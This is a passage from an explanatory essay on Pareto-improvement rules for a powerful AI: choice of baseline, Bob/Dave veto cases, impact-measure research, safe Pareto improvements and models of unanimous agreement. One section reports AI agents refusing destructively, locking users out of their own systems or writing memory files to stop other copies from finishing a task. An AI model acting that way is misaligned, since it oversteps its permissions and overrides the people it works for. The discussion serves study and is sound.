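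Neither of them can settle the matter, because nobody has specified extrapolation precisely enough to try it out. Cederborg cannot show that a Bob would remain, so "the list is empty" is an unproven prediction. It seems fairly safe, because extrapolation could put an option on the list only if it changed every Bob or removed every objection like Dave's.

Designers could look for a procedure certain to change Bob, but Cederborg thinks such a procedure would have to rewrite his whole moral framework in ways he would find horrific. Randall accepted that Bob might be horrified and called this a risk with every CEV proposal. Randall thought that if Bob's preferences survived, this would be "fatal to all forms of CEV", and the priority would then be to fail without creating an AI that tortures people.

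### Weaker and self-dismantling AIs

Randall also looked for options that Bob might accept without changing his views. The AI could make twenty cakes and then dismantle itself, so that no unethical AI would remain. Randall recognized the likely objection that Bob presumably cares about the whole course of events and not only how it ends. A less strict Bob might think that baking twenty cakes hardly determines the fate of the world, but Cederborg's Bob thinks that the AI determined it by deciding to do nothing else.

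Randall then suggested that the parliament could create a second AI that was unable to punish Dave and so had no duty to. Alternatively, it could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each of which would improve the world without determining its fate. Cederborg replied that Bob objects to the AI that creates the others. For Bob, building a successor that cannot punish is morally the same as not punishing, and releasing many human-level AIs itself determines the world's fate.

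At this stage, Randall put the chance that people like Bob leave no Pareto improvements at 20 per cent, which he considered high enough to justify more research. He gave three reasons for not going higher, with a rough probability for each:

- Bob's beliefs don't survive extrapolation (20 per cent).
- Some Pareto improvement is compatible with them, such as the AI that cannot punish (50 per cent).
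- The parliament of extrapolated minds finds some ingenious solution (80 per cent).

Randall warned that his figures were neither stable nor precise, and they are not quite consistent. If the three reasons were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8 per cent. The figures still show how much the chance of an empty list depends on each reason. The third is the weakest, because the delegates receive the list only after the test has emptied it, and the rule doesn't let them add to it. Without the third reason, the chance of an empty list rises to 40 per cent. If Cederborg is also right about successor AIs, it rises to 80 per cent, and the only remaining reason to expect a non-empty list is that extrapolation may change people like Bob.

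Randall later wrote that he had missed a key point, that davidad's baseline is a world with no superintelligence. In his restatement of the argument, creating the AI brings about a Dark Future even if the AI does nothing or makes a single cake. The baseline contains no such AI, so no option is at least as good for Bob as the baseline. Randall called this argument "100% correct", said that an extrapolated Bob could reach the same position, and proposed a different baseline.

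### Demands and prohibitions

Bob demands that the AI punish Dave, which is a requirement about what must happen. A prohibition, such as "do not punish Dave", concerns only what the AI itself must not do. An agent can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Every prohibition permits doing nothing, so prohibitions alone never rule out every option.

Acceptance sets have no such guaranteed member. The baseline would be a guaranteed member if it were available, because everyone finds it exactly as good as itself. But the baseline is a world in which the AI never existed, and an AI that already exists cannot bring that about.

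Some AI companies already use prohibitions of this kind. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude language models, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* contains seven hard constraints. Claude must never:

- give serious help to people seeking weapons capable of mass casualties
- give serious help to attacks on critical infrastructure or safety systems
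- create malicious code that could do significant damage
- clearly and substantially undermine the company's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI
- take part in an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity
- help anyone seize illegitimate and unprecedented control over society
- generate child sexual abuse material.

Claude is not supposed to weigh its seven hard constraints against anything else. Anthropic compares them to "filters on the space of acceptable actions", and the Pareto test also works as a filter. But Claude can always comply with all seven constraints at once, because refusal "is always compatible with Claude’s hard constraints".

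This guarantee depends on how Anthropic worded the constraints. It defines them as things Claude should "always or never do", but every item on the list is a "never". Adding a single "always" could make the list impossible to satisfy. Anthropic gives the example of a bioweapons attack that Claude could prevent only by undermining human oversight. Under the current constraints, Claude should not intervene, because it must not assist such attacks but has no duty to stop them. If Claude also had to prevent every such attack, both intervening and refusing would break a constraint. Anthropic admits that the current constraints have "unattractive implications" in such cases, but accepts them for the sake of predictability and reliability.

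Refusal also has to be passive for the guarantee to hold. The forum post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) describes refusals in which AI agents lock someone out of their own system, or write memory files to stop other copies of the agent from finishing the task. Such actions could themselves break a constraint. hadad thinks an agent should stop and tell the user it cannot help.

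Prohibitions always leave the agent a permitted option, but that option may not help anyone. Even a passive refusal can be a poor result. Anthropic warns that refusing too readily has serious downsides and may conflict with Claude's other priorities.

If all eight billion people only prohibited certain acts by the AI itself, it could satisfy everyone by doing nothing, and could then look for useful things to do that nobody had forbidden. Dave's constraint is of this kind, because he only asks the AI to leave him alone, but Bob considers inaction a violation.

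## Which situation should serve as the baseline

Davidad's rule lets Bob veto everything because it compares each option with a world that an existing AI can no longer bring about. When Randall accepted this argument, he kept the Pareto test and looked for a better baseline. The random dictator remained the negotiation baseline.

### No superintelligence

davidad's baseline protects people against losses from the project itself. A citizen who would have had a decent life without the AI can veto any plan that gives her a worse one. If nobody cared who was in charge or what happened to their enemies, many plans would pass, such as a free cure for a disease that nobody profits from. With Bob and Dave among the parties, none would. The baseline also depends on a guess about how history would have gone without the AI, and parties may guess differently.

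### An AI that does nothing

Randall proposed that the baseline should be whatever happens if the AI takes no action. The AI already exists by the time it considers its options. If building it was a moral error, nobody can undo that, so he thought the AI should judge each option by its effect on the future. Bob can then no longer object to an option for containing an AI, because the baseline contains one too.

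The new baseline also makes the special instruction for an empty list unnecessary. Doing nothing is now both the baseline b and an available option. Since uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(b) for every party i, doing nothing always passes. The list can now be "empty" only in the sense that it contains no Pareto improvement. In that case, the AI may only do nothing or something that every party finds exactly as good as doing nothing.

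Cederborg responded with the example of Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't consider something a person if it never acts. To Bob2, an idle AI cannot be unethical, so a world that contains one is not a Dark Future. But if the AI bakes a single cake while Dave goes unpunished, Bob2 sees it as an agent that has neglected its duty. The three men's positions, using the scores from the earlier example, are as follows:

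| | Bob | Bob2 | Dave | Passes against "no AI" | Passes against "AI does nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No AI (no longer available)* | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| AI does nothing | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | no (Bob) | yes |
| AI makes everyone rich and leaves Dave alone | −900 | −900 | 100 | no (Bob, Bob2) | no (Bob2) |
| AI makes everyone rich and punishes Dave | 100 | 100 | −900 | no (Dave) | no (Dave) |

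Randall's baseline would work if Bob and Dave were the only parties. Bob hates the option that makes everyone rich and leaves Dave alone, but he would accept it because he hates an idle AI slightly more. Bob2 doesn't share that view of an idle AI, so he lacks Bob's reason to accept the option. Cederborg considers both Bob's and Bob2's views of an idle AI reasonable and expects each to be held by many people in a population of billions. Bob and Bob2 differ in their values, so learning new facts would not remove the disagreement.

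Randall found Bob2's objection much less convincing than Bob's. He did not claim to have solved the problem, but he no longer thought it was the biggest one.

He has a better defence in his own remark that if the AI did nothing, its creators would probably try something else, or another group would. Suppose Bob2 thinks there is a chance q that somebody will then build an AI that acts and leaves Dave alone. If he expects nothing else from that AI, he scores the baseline at −1,000q, so he will accept the option worth −900 if q is at least 0.9 and veto it otherwise.

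Randall's baseline does not protect people from harm the AI's creators do while building it. If the creators drain a river to cool their computers, the people downstream have already lost the river in the baseline, so they cannot object to its loss.

### How far the baseline can be lowered

A worse baseline should make people easier to please. Cederborg considered an extreme case, the "Unpleasant Pareto Baseline", in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they were on fire for as long as it can. He did not suggest that anyone would build such an AI. Most people would accept almost any alternative to this baseline, but Gregg and Jeff would still block every improvement in anyone's life.

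To see why a terrible baseline can fail to help, let b be the old baseline and b′ the new one. Suppose every party finds b′ no better than b. If party i accepted option x before, then

uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(b) ≥ uᵢ(b′)

and she still accepts it. Every option that passed before still passes, and others may join it. But if one party prefers b′ to b, she will now reject any option that she scores between the two, and the list may lose options as well as gain them.

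Both cases can occur in the valley. When a flood replaced "nothing built" as the baseline, no resident's reference score rose, and the number of passing projects went from two to four. Now suppose Karl builds boats and scores the flood at 8 instead of 6. He rejects the clinic, which he scores at 7, even though all three residents would be better off with it than with nothing built. The footbridge and the dam still pass.

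Gregg and Jeff resemble Karl the boat builder, since each sees something good in a world where heretics burn. Bob2 is a milder case. Changing the baseline from "no AI" to "AI does nothing" lowered Bob's reference score by 1,000 points but didn't change Bob2's, so Bob2 still accepts only the outcomes he accepted before.

When a lower baseline widens the choice, it also weakens people's protection. Any option that passes only under the lower baseline failed under the old one because at least one party counted it as a loss. This is how Mei lost her veto over the dam because of the flood.

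The AI could also bring about the unpleasant baseline itself, which passes the test because it leaves no one worse off than the baseline. If Gregg and Jeff vetoed everything else, the AI would have to set everyone on fire. If designers choose a baseline that the AI could bring about, they should therefore be willing to accept it as the final result.

### A fair starting point

The philosopher David Gauthier faced a similar problem in his contractarian theory, which derives moral rules from a bargain that self-interested people could all accept. He did not want people to profit from harm they had already done, so he started the bargain from a hypothetical situation in which nobody has gained by making others worse off.

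In the earlier water example, Ines and Karl had to divide twelve hours of pumped water, and Ines's well ran dry. Suppose it ran dry because Karl deepened his own well, raising that well's value to him from 2 points to 5. If bargaining starts from the present situation, with fallbacks of 0 and 5, Nash's rule gives Karl eight and a half hours. If it starts from the situation before he dug, with fallbacks of 2 and 2, each gets six hours.

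The same starting point could serve as a Pareto baseline.

| Hours for Ines and Karl | Passes against the present | Passes against the fair starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 11 | yes | no (Ines) |
| 6 and 6 | yes | yes |
| 8 and 4 | no (Karl) | yes |

This baseline protects Ines against a wrong that is already part of the present situation, and it removes Karl's incentive to harm her before the talks begin. But the parties must agree on who has wronged whom. Karl may blame a drought, and Bob would say that the real injustice is that Dave has gone unpunished and that any fair baseline should correct this. Even where the facts are clear, people who would end up worse off than they are today have a reason to obstruct the project, and davidad wanted a Pareto requirement partly to avoid such resistance.

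*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also bases its proposal on agreement, but it proposes many AI systems instead of one powerful AI that serves the combined preferences of humanity. Each system would follow standards suited to its role, and all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate those standards.

This would make it much easier to choose a baseline. A hospital's staff and patients could compare a scheduling assistant with the existing appointment system. Bob would probably not object, because the assistant does not determine the fate of the world. The choice is easier because the proposal avoids davidad's task, which was to say what an AI should do if it is powerful enough to change everybody's life at once.

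### Whose forecast of a world without the AI

If one project stops, another group may build a superintelligence, perhaps a dangerous one. Taken literally, davidad's baseline of "no superintelligence" leaves this possibility out. The baseline may therefore be much better than any world people could really get, and a party could veto her best real option for falling short of it. The alternative baseline is the world without this particular AI, but then somebody has to predict what would happen in that world.

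Suppose Ines and Karl both score a future without a dangerous AI at 0 and a disaster caused by one at −100. Ines thinks that without the project there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster, while Karl puts it at 1 per cent, so her baseline is −50 and his is −1. If a plan prevents the disaster but brings surveillance that both score at −10, Ines accepts it and Karl vetoes it. Karl's optimism is enough to block the plan, even though he and Ines want the same things.

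Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied how a machine should act for two players whose beliefs differ. He looked for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning policies that nobody can improve for one player without a loss to the other. Suppose the players start with weights w₁ and w₂, which settle how much each of them counts. Let P₁ be the probability that player 1 gave in advance to what the machine has since observed, and let E₁ be the score that she now expects from an action. A Pareto-optimal machine has to choose the action with the largest value of

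w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

The machine must therefore judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs and, over time, give more weight to the player who better predicted the machine's observations.

In Critch's example, Alice and her partner own a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and her partner is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it sees red and to her partner if it sees green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points, compared with 20 from an equal split.

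If Alice and her partner start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice counts nine times as much as her partner. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 (leaving out the equal starting weights), so the robot gives her all of it. A robot with fixed equal weights would always split the cake. Critch proved that for any fixed weights, at least one player expects less than she would from the bet.

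The bet also shows that the result of a Pareto test can depend on whose forecast is used. With the equal split as the baseline, the bet passes if each player's own forecast is used, because both then prefer the bet. If the AI instead imposes a single forecast that gives red a probability of r, Alice's expected score is 30r and her partner's is 30 × (1 − r). These add up to 30, so at least one of them expects no more than the 15 they would get from the equal split, and the bet fails whatever r is.

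Critch's theorem does not supply a baseline, because even a policy that serves only player 1 is Pareto-optimal. He noted that a policy may leave a player with less than she could get without an agreement. He also assumed that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A player might exaggerate her alternatives to get a better deal, and he left this as an open problem.

There are at least three forecasts that could define a baseline:

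- **Each party's own forecast.** This fits davidad's wish for improvements by the citizens' own lights, but it gives every sincere optimist a veto and rewards insincere ones.
- **The AI's forecast.** Parties could no longer gain by exaggerating, but whoever trained the AI could lower everyone's protection by teaching it to expect a catastrophe.
- **The forecast each party would make after extrapolation.** More knowledge should bring the parties' forecasts closer together, and the AI would not have to rely on what they claim to believe.

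The third choice seems best for a rule that already works with extrapolated preferences. But it would do less to win over today's governments, which have to decide whether to support the project based on their current forecasts.

Even judging a plan by a party's own forecast protects her only before the outcome is known. If the robot sees red, Alice's partner gets no cake, although he could have had half. Designers therefore also have to say whether a plan must leave nobody worse off in expectation or in every possible case.

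### What research on side effects found

Computer scientists faced a smaller version of the baseline problem when they tried to stop AI agents from causing incidental damage, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world had moved from a baseline. A large enough reward could outweigh the penalty, so the penalty was not a hard constraint. The researchers compared three baselines in simple grid worlds.

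One possible baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. The agent still took the sushi off the belt under two of the three ways of measuring change. Once the customer had eaten the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state, so the agent had a reason to stop the customer from eating it. A Pareto baseline fixed at today's world would have a similar fault, because a shopkeeper who was about to lose her customers to a better shop could veto any plan that did not save her business.

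The second baseline was inaction, or how the world would have developed if the agent had done nothing from the start. The agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken in the baseline. Some versions that penalized only losses avoided this mistake. A Pareto test also counts only losses, but rescuing one person may make another worse off. If an AI saved a rich man who would otherwise have died, his heir could prefer the baseline and veto the rescue.

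Krakovna and colleagues mention two definitions of inaction: the agent was never switched on, or it is on but takes no action. The difference doesn't matter in their grid worlds, because the simulated customer does not care whether the agent exists. When people do care, this difference separates davidad's baseline from Randall's.

The third baseline was stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both of the earlier failures in these tests, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would fail for an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. Coffee would spill in the crash anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it. A powerful AI could create the same situation on a larger scale. Once it ran the hospitals and the power supply, people would accept nearly anything to keep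 it from stopping, so their vetoes would protect them less as they came to depend on it more.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes another fault of stepwise inaction. Once an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, the open door is part of what happens by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Under a Pareto rule with this baseline, parties could not demand that the AI put right the lasting effects of its earlier actions.

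In the comments on the post, a reader asked whether a baseline should count for less when the default is terrible, such as a pedestrian's death. Vika replied that a baseline describes "what happens by default", not what should happen. If nobody deploys an agent and someone dies, she does not count the death as part of the agent's impact. This is a sensible way to measure what a machine has changed, but Bob would reject it because he holds a powerful AI responsible for what it fails to do. Designers can keep such judgements out of the definition of the baseline, but the parties will still apply them when they score the options.

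### Improving on a default that nobody can predict

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how people play a game or negotiate that leaves nobody worse off, and sometimes leaves somebody better off, whatever they would otherwise have done. It therefore doesn't require a forecast of what they would have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea for people who send representatives to play on their behalf.

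*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a small example in which two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. They meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. The first number in each cell is the first person's score.

| | Second assistant: slot 1 | Second assistant: slot 2 | Second assistant: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
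| **First assistant: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **First assistant: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **First assistant: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two people could agree in advance to meet in slot 3, but each might refuse because she expects the other to give in. Suppose they agree instead to meet in slot 3 only if their assistants choose different slots. Six cells then change from 0, 0 to 1, 1, and the other three stay the same. Neither person does worse in any cell, so both can accept the change without predicting what the assistants will do.

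This works only if the assistants don't become more stubborn once a clash does less harm. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore consider programs that can read each other's code. The programs first work out what they would have done by default, and renegotiate only if the result is wasteful. If the players believe that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate, each prefers to be willing. Each would accept renegotiation at least up to the point where both receive the lowest score they could get in any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes here are 3, 1 and 1, 3, so that point is 1, 1, the same as slot 3.

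The research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues work, lists reasons why a party might still refuse to take part in a safe improvement. The others might bargain harder because she is willing to take part, whether or not they take part themselves. The parties might also insist on different safe improvements, which would create a new bargaining problem.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A driver who is sure that the other will swerve has no reason to accept a coin toss to decide who swerves, even if the toss seems fair. A driver may also claim to be sure when she isn't. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the drivers commit in advance to a second game with better scores.

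| Moves of players 1 and 2 | Original scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5. The ranking of the outcomes and the relative distances between them stay the same, so the players have no reason to choose differently. The extra points come from a third move for player 2, conceding, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to her. She would never do this unprompted, but the players can agree that she will concede and that they will share the 8 points. If they choose "dare, swerve" in the new game, player 2 concedes and player 1 gives her 3 of the 8 points.

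If both choose to dare, they run a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the original crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. They can't rule out the crash entirely, because both would then have more reason to dare.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player. With payments allowed, safe improvements were substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. Payments also made it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they can shift gains from one player to the other.

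Two other recent papers deal with how people might use such improvements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play tomorrow. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game is better for both players without knowing how they would play either. An AI designer is in a similar position when choosing a bargaining procedure for people whose behaviour nobody can predict.

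In principle, the same method could replace a forecast of the world without the AI. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention two parties who would go to war over a territory. Instead of fighting, their delegates could hold a lottery that gives each side the territory with its probability of winning the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the parties could honour the result of a simulated war, so they would not have to agree on the odds. An AI could try to do this for every conflict it replaced, but it would have to work out what would have happened without the AI, which is far harder for the history of the world than for two scheduling programs.

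A safe improvement also requires something that the parties can gain together. The payments in the Chicken example assume that players can transfer points to each other without loss. Bob and Dave would both refuse such payments, so if the default is a world without AI, any change that introduces an AI still makes at least one of them worse off.

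## How the odds change with the number of parties and options

Bob2 was enough to defeat Randall's baseline, but Randall had another reason to expect Pareto improvements. He accepted that the AI would face many trillions of hard constraints, but said it might have even more actions to choose from, "with septillions of reachable stars". He suspected that many Pareto improvements would exist unless some constraints were "pathological", like those of Gregg and Jeff. Cederborg answered that if one constraint requires something and another forbids it, the number of actions makes no difference.

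Neither of them calculated the odds. The three models below do, but they are only illustrations, and their results differ widely because they make different assumptions about how people's preferences are related.

### Coin-toss preferences

Suppose the AI has 10²⁴ options, and each party decides whether to accept each option by an independent toss of a fair coin. The chance that all n parties accept a particular option is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected number of options that everyone accepts is 10²⁴/2ⁿ.

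With ten parties, about 10²¹ options pass. With 80 parties, the expected number that pass falls just below one, because 2⁸⁰ is slightly more than 10²⁴. With a hundred parties, the chance that any option passes is less than one in a million. With eight billion parties, the number of options would need to have 2.4 billion digits for even one to be expected to pass.

The list still runs out quickly if the parties are easier to please than a coin:

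| Chance that a party accepts a random option | Number of parties at which 10²⁴ options run out |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80 |
| 90% | 520 |
| 99% | 5,500 |
| 99.9999% | 55 million |

For the list to last for eight billion people, each of them could reject only about seven options in a billion.

This calculation undercounts the options, because Randall was counting stars, and an option is a plan for all the stars together. If the AI can use each star in one of two ways, 80 stars allow 2⁸⁰ plans. Each extra star doubles the number of plans and each extra party halves the number that pass, so a septillion stars would easily be enough for eight billion people.

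But independent tosses are no longer plausible once the options are plans. Two plans might differ only in how the AI uses one distant star, yet a person's verdict on each would depend on a separate toss. A man who rejected the first plan because it let a heretic go free would have an even chance of accepting the second, which lets the same heretic go free. A more realistic model has to let people's reasons carry over from one plan to the next.

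### Stars as dimensions

Suppose instead that a plan is a list of d numbers, one for each star, giving how far the AI moves that star's resources towards one use or another. The baseline is zero for every star. Each party has a preference direction, also a list of d numbers, giving how much she gains or loses per unit of change at each star. Her total gain from a plan is the sum of these effects across all the stars, so if she likes a plan, she dislikes its exact opposite.

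This illustration assumes that each party's gains are linear in the changes the AI makes, that the AI can move slightly from the baseline in any direction, and that the directions the parties prefer are random, with each as likely as its opposite. It suits Randall's do-nothing baseline better than davidad's, which is a world without the AI, because an existing AI cannot make a small change to a world in which it doesn't exist.

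When the AI's options have two dimensions, such as the water level in the valley and the area of woodland, a straight line through the baseline separates the changes each resident likes from those she dislikes. The lines of three residents cut the plane into six wedges, and each resident likes either all or none of the changes within a wedge. Three residents can be pleased or displeased in eight combinations, but only six of these occur, one per wedge. Each resident could just as easily have had the opposite taste, so all eight combinations are equally likely to be missing. The chance that some change pleases all three is therefore 6/8, or 75 per cent.

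*From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains how the same kind of counting works in any number of dimensions. The result is Wendel's theorem. For n random directions in d dimensions, the chance that some plan improves things for everyone is

[C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n − 1. With ten dimensions, the chances are:

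| Parties | Chance of a plan that improves things for everyone |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) points out that the formula also gives the chance of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The chance is one half when there are twice as many parties as dimensions, so eight billion parties need four billion dimensions for an even chance of agreement. Half a million more dimensions would make agreement practically certain, and half a million fewer would make it practically impossible, because the share of heads hardly varies over billions of tosses.

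The AI can adjust each party's gain separately if there are at least as many dimensions as parties and no party's direction is a combination of the others'. A septillion dimensions would be far more than enough, at about 125 trillion for each person, so Randall's instinct is correct on these assumptions.

Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give a new proof that shows which assumptions matter. They start from a fixed set of directions, reverse them in every possible combination, and count the combinations for which no common improvement exists. If the original directions then shift gradually, each combination that enters the count replaces one that leaves it, so the total stays the same whether people's directions cluster or spread out evenly. The proof requires that reversing any party's direction leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that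 no d of the directions are linearly dependent, meaning that none of the d is a combination of the others.

Real people's preferences are less evenly balanced, since nearly everyone would prefer health to disease, and this should make agreement easier. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a theorem by Wagner and Welzl that applies when the parties' directions come independently from the same smooth distribution. Under the theorem, a common improvement is least likely when every possible change would please exactly half the population. Wendel's formula gives the chance in that case, so it is a lower bound for populations with more shared interests.

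A more serious problem is that a septillion stars provide a septillion dimensions only if people care about each star separately. Most people would not mind which of two distant stars powered their city. If everybody judged a plan by the same ten features, such as total wealth, who is in charge and what happens to heretics, there would be only ten dimensions, no matter how many stars the AI could reach.

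In that case a little dissent is enough to prevent agreement. Suppose that even the most popular direction of change fails to benefit one person in a thousand. A general bound proved by Hayakawa and colleagues then implies that, for a random group of at least 3 × 10 × 1,000 = 30,000 people, the chance that some change benefits all of them is less than one in a thousand.

### Exactly opposed parties

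Random draws from a smooth distribution practically never produce two exactly opposite directions. People's demands are more likely to be exactly opposed, because one person may refuse the very thing another demands. Gordan's theorem implies that, in the model, no option can strictly satisfy both demands in such a pair.

Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, uses the theorem to study problems with many objectives at once. Let gᵢ be party i's preference direction. Exactly one of the following is then true:

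- Some direction of change benefits every party.
- There are weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, for which λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ = 0.

The two cannot both be true. If a change benefited every party, the weighted average of their gains would be positive. But if the weighted average of their directions is zero, the weighted average of their gains from any change is also zero.

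Suppose Karl gains three points for every metre the river rises, Ines loses two, and neither cares about anything else. If Karl has a weight of 2/5, Ines 3/5, and everybody else zero, the weighted average is 2/5 × 3 − 3/5 × 2 = 0, so no change can benefit everyone. This is true for any number of dimensions, whatever the other eight billion people want. Karl and Ines don't have to feel equally strongly, as long as they want opposite things.

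A Pareto improvement doesn't have to benefit everyone, so this result is weaker than it looks. The AI could leave the river alone and plant an orchard for Mei without affecting Karl or Ines. To rule out this kind of improvement as well, weights that are positive for every party would have to make the average zero. Each opposed pair therefore removes only one dimension. A billion such pairs would remove at most a billion of the septillion dimensions, and the AI could use the rest to help the remaining six billion people.

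An opposed pair rules out every option only if all of them affect the issue that divides the pair, as with Bob and Dave. The same would be true of Karl and Ines if every action the AI could take changed the level of the river.

Parties who are almost opposed can still agree, but they gain little. *Holder continuity of the steepest descent direction for multiobjective optimization* (2018) describes how to find the best common direction, which is the shortest weighted average of the parties' directions. If every party's direction has length 1, the length of this average is the gain that a step of length 1 can guarantee to everyone. For two parties whose directions are 179 degrees apart, that gain is less than 0.01, which is less than 1 per cent of what each could gain by choosing the step herself.

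Large numbers of people have a similar effect even when nobody is hostile to anyone else. If eight billion people each care about something different, so that all their directions are at right angles, the length is 1/√8,000,000,000, or about 1/89,000. Everybody can still gain, but the AI has to make a change about 89,000 times as large to give each person what one step in her own direction would have given her.

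These results concern small steps away from the baseline. Sampaio shows that if the parties' objectives have a suitable curvature (for scores, this means diminishing returns), then wherever no small step improves things for everyone, no large step does either. Without that curvature, a large step might still benefit everyone. For example, digging a tunnel halfway through a mountain wastes the whole valley's money, but finishing it could benefit everyone there.

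### A gain that everybody shares

The third illustration starts from the benefits that a powerful AI could bring to nearly everyone, such as cures for diseases. Suppose a plan changes each party's score by the same shared gain S plus a personal difference. The differences are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A party rejects the plan if her personal difference is below −S. For eight billion people, the results are:

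| Shared gain, in standard deviations | Expected number of losers | Chance that nobody loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion | practically 0 |
| 2 | 180 million | practically 0 |
| 4 | 250,000 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 2,300 | practically 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.04% |
| 6.3 | about 1 | about 30% |
| 7 | 0.01 | 99% |

The shared gain needed to bring the expected number of losers down to one grows slowly with population size. It is about 3.7 standard deviations for a town of 8,000, about 6.3 for eight billion people, and 6.7 for 80 billion.

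Extra options also lower the required gain only slightly. Suppose the AI can choose among 10²⁴ plans with the same shared gain, and that everyone's personal differences are drawn independently for each plan. We can then expect one plan to have no losers even if the average plan has about 55. This lowers the required gain from 6.3 to about 5.7 standard deviations.

These results depend heavily on the normal distribution, in which extreme differences are very rare. If instead one person in x³ has a personal loss larger than x, the shared gain has to reach 2,000 before the expected number of losers falls to one, because 2,000³ is eight billion. Nobody has measured how people's reactions to a superintelligence are distributed, and ordinary surveys provide little information about the few people at the extreme, on whom the answer depends.

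Some people might also refuse every plan, whatever it offered them. If one person in a billion would, the expected number of refusers in a population of eight billion is eight, and the chance that there are none is about e⁻⁸, or one in 3,000. For an even chance that nobody refuses, refusers would have to be rarer than one in 11.5 billion. Neither a larger shared gain nor more plans would change these odds, since the same people would reject every plan. Bob and Dave together have the same effect as one such refuser.

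### Drexler's argument from abundance

The case for expecting a large shared gain comes from Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), he argued that if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources, fighting over them might seem silly because cooperation would be a safer way to be better off. His later essay *Paretotopian goal alignment* (Drexler, 2024) argues that the prospect of such gains can reduce greed and conflict even when dividing up the resources is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

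In a simple example, two countries start with one unit of resources each, and a country's score rises by one point whenever its resources grow tenfold. If they cooperate, they can split 2,000 units equally and score 3 points each. A country that was certain to win 90 per cent by fighting would get 1,800 units and score about 3.26 points, only 0.26 more than by sharing. If there were more than an 8 per cent chance that the war would destroy the new resources and leave the country where it started, sharing would be the better choice.

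Abundance also makes it easier for an unfair division to pass the Pareto test. If average resources grow a thousandfold, someone who started with the average amount and now gets only a five-hundredth of an equal share still has twice as much as before.

In the third model, though, the shared gain matters only relative to personal differences. If both grow a thousandfold, the number of losers stays the same. This could happen with people who care about their rank. If Ines and Karl each want to be the richer of the two, making both a thousand times richer satisfies neither any better. And Drexler's argument is about competition for resources, so it gives no reason to expect Bob to change his mind.

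Drexler's argument therefore supports broad agreement better than unanimous agreement. A shared gain of five standard deviations would benefit all but a few thousand people on Earth. That would be a triumph under almost any political system, but the plan would still fail under davidad's rule because of those few thousand people.

### How few people can prove a conflict

Cederborg could show that his list was empty by naming two people. Other conflicts may involve more people, and Helly's theorem gives a limit on how many if each party's acceptance set is convex. A party's set is convex if, whenever she accepts two plans, she also accepts every compromise between them.

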